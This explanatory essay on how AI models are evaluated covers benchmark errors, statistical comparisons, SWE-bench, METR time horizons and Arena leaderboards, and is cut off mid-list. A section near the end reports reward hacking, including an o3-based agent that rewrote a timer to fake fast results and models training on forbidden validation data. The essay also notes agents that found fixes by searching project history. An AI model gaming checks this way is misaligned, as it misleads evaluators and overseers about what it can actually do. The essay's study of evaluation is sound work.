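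That jump comes mostly from removing 86 questions. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 right answers, and 95 out of the remaining 116 would be 82%. The new score therefore depends heavily on whether the physicists were right that all 86 were defective. They looked for defects only among questions GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which favors that model, since any flawed questions it was marked correct on stayed in. Still, scores for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by 29 and 24 points, and another physicist can easily verify a fault such as a missing definition. In one problem from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, the energy of a system of spins could take two values differing by a factor of four, depending on a convention the question left out.

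Grading programs caused most of the apparent failures on two of the other sets. In a PHYBench problem, a rope holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top, and the answer key gives the tension as $\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$, where $P$ is the weight of a ball. GPT-5.6 Sol answered $\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$, which is the same quantity, but scored zero because the grading program compared the form of the expressions. Some failures were real, including one on a problem that asked for the sum of three numbers called symmetry factors. In each of four attempts, the model found all three correctly but added their reciprocals.

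A model's score can depend on how the questions are presented, even when the answer key is perfect. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) found gaps of roughly 13 to 75% between the best and worst orderings of the same options. Models tend to favor certain positions, especially when they are unsure. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only formatting, such as separators and capital letters, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points for one Llama 2 model. These are extreme results from models that are now old, so they don't show how large the effect is in current ones. Evaluators can easily account for the effect by shuffling the options, trying several formats, and reporting the spread of scores.

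Some multiple-choice questions can be answered from the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, showed four models only the answer options from three benchmarks, including MMLU. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a strategy of always choosing the most common answer, by as much as 33 percentage points. The correct option may be worded more carefully than the others, or the options together may reveal what the question was. In the thyroid example, the four options are blood vessels in the neck, which suggests a question about surgery. Working that out takes some skill, but not the medical knowledge that the question was written to test. Evaluators can therefore test models on the options alone and report that score as the baseline, instead of the 25% expected from random guessing.

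### Fifty unpublished physics problems

New questions with answers that are hard to guess avoid several of these problems. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*, in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Each question had to relate to current research and have a known answer that was not publicly available. The researchers asked for the hardest questions possible but, unlike in Humanity's Last Exam, did not reject questions that models could solve.

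Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. For example, one problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity in the study of black holes and information, for a particular arrangement in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper treats a similar case in five dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, rework its equations for four dimensions, and write a program to solve them numerically, taking care at the endpoints, where ordinary methods fail. Adapting the calculation took one of the paper's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem in the set would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and people in neighboring specialties much longer.

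The answers to such problems are often formulas, which can be written in many equivalent ways. To avoid the kind of mistake PHYBench made with the rope, the researchers added specific values so that every answer became a number or a short list of numbers. For example, a question about how often axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid now gives the axion's mass and speed and the properties of the material. A program can check the result, and a guess is very unlikely to be right.

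Five agents attempted all 50 problems twice, once with web search and once without. They could write and run code both times, and they received no hints.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 |

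Running GPT-6 Astra with web search on the whole set cost $116, or about $2.33 per problem. The one problem it missed asks for an equation that produces a given curve. No agent solved it, and the researchers acknowledge that the solution depends on some play with the terms in the question.

At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have missed several more problems, but when the researchers went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' own solutions. In every case the corrected answer matched the model's. The answer key for a set like this is only as accurate as the specialists' calculations, and GPT-6 Astra was a useful check on them. But this kind of review starts only when the model and the specialist disagree, so it would miss an error they shared, such as a faulty formula both had copied from the literature. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their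 problems, so the researchers can't rule out that an answer leaked.

Removing web search had little effect, which is surprising because many of the problems rely on formulas from particular papers. One problem uses notation that would make no sense to a person who hadn't looked up the background paper. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature, which a working physicist also has to know. This is different from memorizing the answers, which were unpublished.

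These results are strong evidence that the best agents can carry out well-defined calculations across theoretical physics, including ones that would take a specialist a day. Deciding what to calculate is a separate skill. Chandra and colleagues did not measure it, but they report from experience that agents asked to propose new problems dwell on uninteresting details and are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard.

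### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A set of questions is a sample of all the questions someone could have asked, and a different sample would have given a different score. If a model's true success rate is $p$ and the $n$ questions are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the score, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 198}$, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 5.6 points, so it runs from roughly 74% to 86%. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions.

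The margin for GPT-6 Astra's 96.0% is about 2.7 points. OpenAI lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3% on the same test, a difference of between one and two questions. The formula stops working close to 0 or 100%. For 49 right answers out of 50, it gives an upper limit of 102%. A better method, the Wilson interval, puts GPT-6 Astra's success rate on physics problems like these between about 90% and just under 100%.

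Comparing two models by checking whether their intervals overlap wastes information, because both models usually answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for everyone and some are easy for everyone, and neither kind helps to tell the models apart. A paired comparison looks only at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. If $b$ is the number that only the first model got right, and $c$ the number that only the second got right, the difference in scores is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

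$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose one model gets 168 of 198 questions right and another gets 158, a difference of 5.1 points. If we treat the scores as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 13, so the models could be equally good. Now suppose we also know that the first model alone was right on 14 questions and the second alone on 4. Comparing the models question by question gives a paired standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from about 1 to 9, which is reasonable evidence that the first model is better.

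TheoPhysEval allows such a comparison because no agent solved the one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed with web search. GPT-6 Astra therefore solved every problem that Claude Opus 5.5 solved, and three more. If the two were equally good, three such problems would all favor the same one a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses come up all heads or all tails a quarter of the time. The 49 to 46 result is thus weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better at these problems. GPT-6 Astra also solved 15 problems that Gemini 3.8 Flash missed, and missed none that Gemini 3.8 Flash solved. If those two were equally good, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

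The usual formula for the standard error assumes that questions are independent. But questions often come in clusters, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. If each cluster has $m$ questions and results within a cluster have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. With 200 questions in clusters of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is $\sqrt{3}$, so a standard error of 2.8 points becomes 4.9. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for clusters can more than triple the standard error on popular tests.

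The oddest result in TheoPhysEval is that GLM 5.3 did better without web search than with it. A cluster of linked problems about the electronic structure of materials probably explains this. With web search on, GLM made a sign error early in the cluster that carried through to the later answers. Counting those problems as independent would make one error look like several pieces of evidence that web search is harmful.

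Sampling also adds chance variation to the model's replies. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each setting to save money. Ansari and colleagues ran each question four times. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 78.7% of attempts and solved 91.4% of the questions at least once. The first figure matters to a user who will ask once, and the second to a user who can recognize a correct answer among four. Repeating each question averages out the chance variation in the replies, but not the variation that comes from which questions the test contains.

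## Tasks checked by running the result

Many useful tasks have no single correct answer. Two programmers who fix the same bug will usually write different code, and both fixes may be good. Evaluators can still grade such work automatically by running it and checking what happens. This lets them test models on longer and more realistic tasks than exam questions, but the score covers only what they check.

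### Programs, databases and proofs

For code, the usual check is a unit test, a short program that runs the model's code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues released HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, one test might run the function on 4, 9 and 7 and require the answer 7. The function earns the point only if it passes every test, regardless of how the code is written.

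Unit tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. Suppose a function should return the second-largest distinct number in a list. A faulty version that sorts the list and takes the next-to-last item returns 9 for the list 4, 9, 9, when the correct answer is 4. It still passes if none of the tests use a list with repeats. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and some scores fell by more than a quarter.

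Agents often change something other than a program, such as a database, so evaluators check its state after the agent finishes. In *τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), an agent works as a customer service representative for a shop or an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can edit a database of orders or bookings. Afterward, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced. An agent that exchanges the wrong item fails, even if the conversation went smoothly. The program also checks the agent's replies for required information, but it would miss many false promises made to the customer.

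In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A proof that passes is correct, which is a much stronger guarantee than a few unit tests can give, and mathematicians now use proof checkers on newly proved theorems. The remaining risk is a mistake in translating the problem into Lean, which can make the theorem false or trivially easy. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A translation of "if $a - b = 0$, then $a = b$" that uses natural numbers is therefore false, and no model could prove it. If a mistake makes the assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and a model can get credit without doing the intended mathematics.

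### Several attempts at one task

An automatic check makes it cheap to let a model try many times. The usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. Evaluators could estimate it by making $k$ attempts at each task, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number $n$, count the $c$ attempts that pass, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

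The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from the $n$. The top is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts that all failed. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 3 pass. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them use only the seven failures. The fraction is 21/252, or about 0.08, so pass@5 is about 0.92. Treating 30% as the model's true success rate and calculating $1 - 0.7^5$ gives a lower estimate, 0.83. Chen and colleagues showed that estimates made this way are too low on average, while the formula's are not. The benchmark score is the average pass@$k$ over all the tasks.

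A model's score can depend heavily on $k$. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure is useful only to a programmer with good tests, since anyone else would have to read up to a hundred programs to find one that works.

A company that relies on an agent to serve customers, by contrast, needs every attempt to succeed. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, the chance that two chosen at random from the ten both pass is 3/45, or about 7%. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed fewer than half of their tasks on a single attempt, and that in the shop it succeeded on all eight attempts less than a quarter of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, but any model whose results vary from run to run will have a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time.

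### SWE-bench and what its tests miss

HumanEval's problems are far smaller than most programming work. In 2023 Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released *SWE-bench*, which contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers later resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program applies the patch, then runs the tests that failed until the developers fixed the issue and the tests that already passed before the fix. All of them must pass. Claude 2, the best model at launch, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

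Some of the tasks were unfair because the issue was too vague to act on or the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks in 2024 and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Companies then used this subset as a standard measure of programming ability, and the best scores passed 80% within about a year and a half.

Later checks found that the tests accepted some wrong patches and rejected some correct ones. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) generated additional tests and found 345 wrong patches that had passed the original tests. Correcting for them affected about a quarter of the entries on the Verified leaderboard. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required a detail that was not in the issue, such as a particular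 function name. OpenAI chose these tasks because models failed them, so the percentage does not apply to the whole set, but the 82 flawed tasks still make up 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%, not far above the best scores at the time.

The fixes had also leaked into the text that models train on, because the projects and their developers' patches are public. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce the original patch, or other details specific to the task, for some of the problems. In September 2025, users reported a second leak, in the test setup: the copy of a project given to the agent could still contain later versions of the code, and some agents had found the fix by searching the project's history. SWE-bench's developers closed this gap. After its audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified.

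Even a correct patch can be one that no project would accept. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject some human patches, so METR had them review original fixes that the projects had accepted, and adjusted the results for how often they rejected those. The agents came from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. The result is therefore better evidence of what passing the tests means than of how useful an agent could be with some supervision.

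### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified is hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's announcement of the paper (2025), the researchers chose task length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one.

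METR first times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4}$, or 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks. The shortest tasks take a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a task that takes about eight hours, which is to speed up a program for testing stock trades by writing code that runs on a graphics chip.

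Each agent then attempts every task six times, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded. The success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, called a logistic curve, in which the probability of success $p$ depends on the logarithm of the human time $t$:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The constant $\alpha$ is higher for more capable models, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $p$ is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If the fit gives $\alpha = 4.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$, with time in minutes, the horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes. The same curve predicts 86% success on tasks that take people 15 minutes and 24% on tasks that take them eight hours. The model's 80% horizon is 26 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon, so anyone quoting a time horizon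 needs to give the success rate with it.

A two-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project. Someone who already knew the code might need much less than two hours, so METR suggests comparing the agent to a new hire or a freelancer.

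### From seven months to less than four

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR updated its set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53, as described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing instructions, errors in scoring, or shortcuts that let an agent pass without doing the work.

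| | Original version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| Time horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher on the new set of tasks, even though the model had not changed. METR attributes most such differences to the new tasks and to chance, and the new figure was well within the old margin of error. The change still shows how much a horizon depends on the tasks. The number of long tasks more than doubled, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, so the long tasks, which mattered most for new models, relied heavily on estimated times.

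New models soon reached the end of that scale. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at the rates METR pays, if an experienced programmer would agree to spend a month on it.

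In November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relaying a report in The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

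That is faster than close observers expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40. Cotra, who now works at METR, revised that forecast within two months, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. The forecast was for the old set of tasks, so it isn't exactly comparable with the November figure, but a work week is at the top of Cotra's range.

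### Checking the scale

The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used a form of item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty together with each model's ability, and let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a task in that range that took people ten times as long was hardly any harder for the models.

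A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the flexible curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they used. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their findings mainly affect models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4. But nobody knows whether difficulty flattens out again somewhere among tasks that take people weeks. If it does, a horizon could rise sharply with little change in the model.

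Nguyen and Fithian also found that a model's repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome more often than the logistic model predicts. If the attempts were independent, all of them would have the same outcome on about 60% of tasks, but this happens on 83%. Repeating the same tasks therefore adds little information, and estimating the horizon precisely requires more tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's method treats each one as exact, although people work at different speeds and many tasks have only a few successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that some people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. If METR's times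 were all off in the same direction by as much as people's times typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that changes all task times by the same factor does not affect it. If every human time should be 2.3 times longer, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times longer, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have found stronger programmers for its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

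These checks don't test whether METR's tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizons for the same models are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's measurements. Some of the staff's requests may also have been impossible for anyone to complete.

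METR's own work still gives reason to expect a large gap. Its tasks come with clear instructions and a scoring program, which few real jobs have. METR found in its 2025 paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later research that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program.

### Tasks that require judgment

Models may be improving fastest at the tasks that are easiest to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress has sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up similarly on tasks without an easy check.

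METR's November update included some of those tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and in another they had to score philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America article that relays MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the proposed evaluations useful and that the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. Press accounts vary in how strongly they state these results, and METR's own conclusions about individual models are more careful. Anthropic let METR test Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, and METR (2026) calls the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

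A result from the month before seems at first to suggest the opposite. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models are good at choosing experiments, which most researchers would call a matter of judgment. The model being tested only describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each has a budget of 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the tasks under the same conditions. At least two experts worked on each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

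The main score compares computing time. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a result that the model reached in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 1.68, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration.

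TasteVal and METR's update tested different parts of judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem with a numerical score, and the models could see each submission's result on a validation set before planning the next experiment. They deliberately chose tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback. A model asked to design a useful evaluation has no such score to improve, and gets feedback on whether its idea is worthwhile only when a researcher reads it. Opus 5.5 could therefore beat experts at searching for a better result while models still struggle to decide what is worth investigating. *rTaste* (2026) takes a step toward testing that skill by giving agents a published paper and letting them choose what to test.

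### When agents cheat the check

An agent can also pass by exploiting the check itself, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes an agent based on OpenAI's o3 that had to make a program run faster. The agent rewrote the timer so that it always reported a fast result. METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, where agents could see the scoring code, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of how often a model will cheat on another.

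Cheating can make an agent look much better than an equally able one. Suppose two agents can each solve 40 of 100 tasks honestly. The first never cheats and scores 40%, while the second cheats successfully on half of the tasks it can't solve and scores 70%. If reviewers catch two-thirds of the cheating and count those runs as failures, the second agent still scores 50%.

Time horizons are even more sensitive to cheating, because honest attempts fail most often on long tasks. If the model with a horizon of 128 minutes cheated successfully in 30% of the runs it would otherwise fail, the task length at which it passes half its runs would rise to about six hours. If it cheated successfully in half of those runs, it would pass at least half the time on tasks of any length, so there would be no 50% horizon to report.

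Evaluators therefore have to inspect how agents reached their results. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before it finalizes a score. Jaffe and Sherburn used an agent based on Opus 5.5 to audit every TasteVal run and confirmed each flagged submission by hand. The most common violation was training on the validation data, which every task forbids. They threw out submissions that broke the rules and used the best remaining one, so models still got credit for honest work. The audit flagged none of the final submissions from the leading models, including Opus 5.5. This is reassuring, though less so for Opus 5.5, because the auditor was built on the same model.

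## Judgments by people and by other models

Many requests have no answer that a program can check. *MT-Bench*, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, includes a request to write "an engaging travel blog post" about Hawaii, then to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. A program can check the first letter of each sentence, but a person or another model has to judge whether the post is engaging.

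Before language models could act as judges, evaluators often scored free text by comparing its words with a reference text. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference. If the reference is "The museum is closed on Mondays", the false answer "The museum is open on Mondays" shares five of its six words, while the correct answer "You can't visit it on a Monday" shares only "on". Counting words works better for translation, where good versions of a sentence tend to use similar words, than for blog posts, where two good ones may have almost nothing in common. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls BLEU and ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, ineffective for open-ended questions and proposes replacing them with votes by users and grading by a strong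 language model.

### Turning votes into ratings

Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, collects people's votes on models' answers. A visitor types any prompt they like, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. Visitors write new prompts every day, so a model can't simply have memorized the test.

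A plain win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating $R$ and predicts the result of a vote from the difference between two ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, and $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. A program uses a form of logistic regression to search for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared without a direct matchup, as long as a chain of other opponents connects them.

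The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change none of them, so a rating can't show whether a model is good enough for a job. The formula also assumes that one number per model is enough to predict the votes. If voters usually preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of ratings could fit all three results.

On November 22, 2026, Arena's main text ranking covered 427 models and was based on about 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. Its 7-point lead over the next model corresponds to winning 51% of votes between the two. Arena also gives each model a range of possible ranks, since the order of such close models may be due to chance.

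Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, had 1,502 points, one fewer than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's models stopped improving between the two releases. Both models may already answer most everyday prompts well enough that voters have little reason to prefer one, even if the newer model can do much harder work.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

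A high rating is valuable publicity, so companies have a reason to tune their models for Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4.

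Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even when the versions are identical. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of ten identical copies will score about 15 points above their true rating on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points above. Singh and colleagues tested two copies of the same small vision model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard.

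In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from this kind of error. LMArena's stronger objection was to the size of the effect, which Singh and colleagues had estimated by simulating private testing. Their figures conflict. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena pointed out that these numbers depend on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive.

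New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the company chose a version that suits Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger vision model, both of which had done well in internal tests. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be due to chance too. LMArena argued that helping a company find its best model is good. That depends on how closely voters' preferences match what other users need. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on Arena was not the one Meta released to the public.

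The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Companies see the prompts that people send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They trained a model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts taken from Arena. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when the mixture had no Arena data and 49.9% when it had 70%, while other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that a language model, rather than people, judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that Arena ratings would rise as much. The experiment is still good evidence that a model can learn to give answers a judge prefers on Arena's kind of prompt without getting much better at other tasks.

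Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that the company's experience there prompted the study. LMArena denied favoring large companies and said its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It has since changed some rules. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that, since September 2025, a model tested privately before release has carried a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company whose model's score appears before release to confirm that the public model will be identical. It still lets companies test several versions privately, and Arena gives those results only to the company involved, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score.

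### What a vote measures

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, added the answers' length and formatting to the regression that produces the ratings. It measured the difference in length between two answers relative to their combined length, so 20 words against 40 counts as a much larger difference than 500 against 520. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient about eight times that of the number of lists, which came second. Adjusting for style dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

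Arena later had a model classify the tone of each answer and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the same rate as for a 100-point lead. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Neither analysis proves that style caused the votes. A longer answer may explain more, and a cheerful answer may also be better, so adjusting scores for length or tone can also remove some credit for real quality.

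*Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that preference leaderboards measure "the persuasiveness of outputs to typical users on typical queries". That is a fair description when voters can't check the answer, as with someone who asks a medical question because they don't know the answer. It is too harsh when the voter is a good judge, as with someone who asks for a birthday poem for a friend and knows better than any expert whether it suits the friend. A vote is direct evidence of which answer a user preferred after reading both, but whether it is also evidence of correctness depends on what the user could verify.

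Arena has begun to use evidence other than votes. In July 2026 it launched a ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as votes. A month earlier it had started ranking agents by what happens during real sessions, such as whether users download the files or have to correct the agent. These signals have problems too. Arena's first score for how well agents respond to correction measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. An agent that made no mistakes earned no credit, so Arena changed the score in September.

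### Language models as judges

Votes are slow to collect, and a developer may want to test a new model every day. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Evaluators use one in several ways:

- For a single score, the judge reads one answer and rates it, for example from 1 to 10. This is cheap, but the judge may give the same score to answers of slightly different quality.
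- For a pairwise choice, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. This is more sensitive, but comparing every pair of 50 models takes 1,225 comparisons per question.
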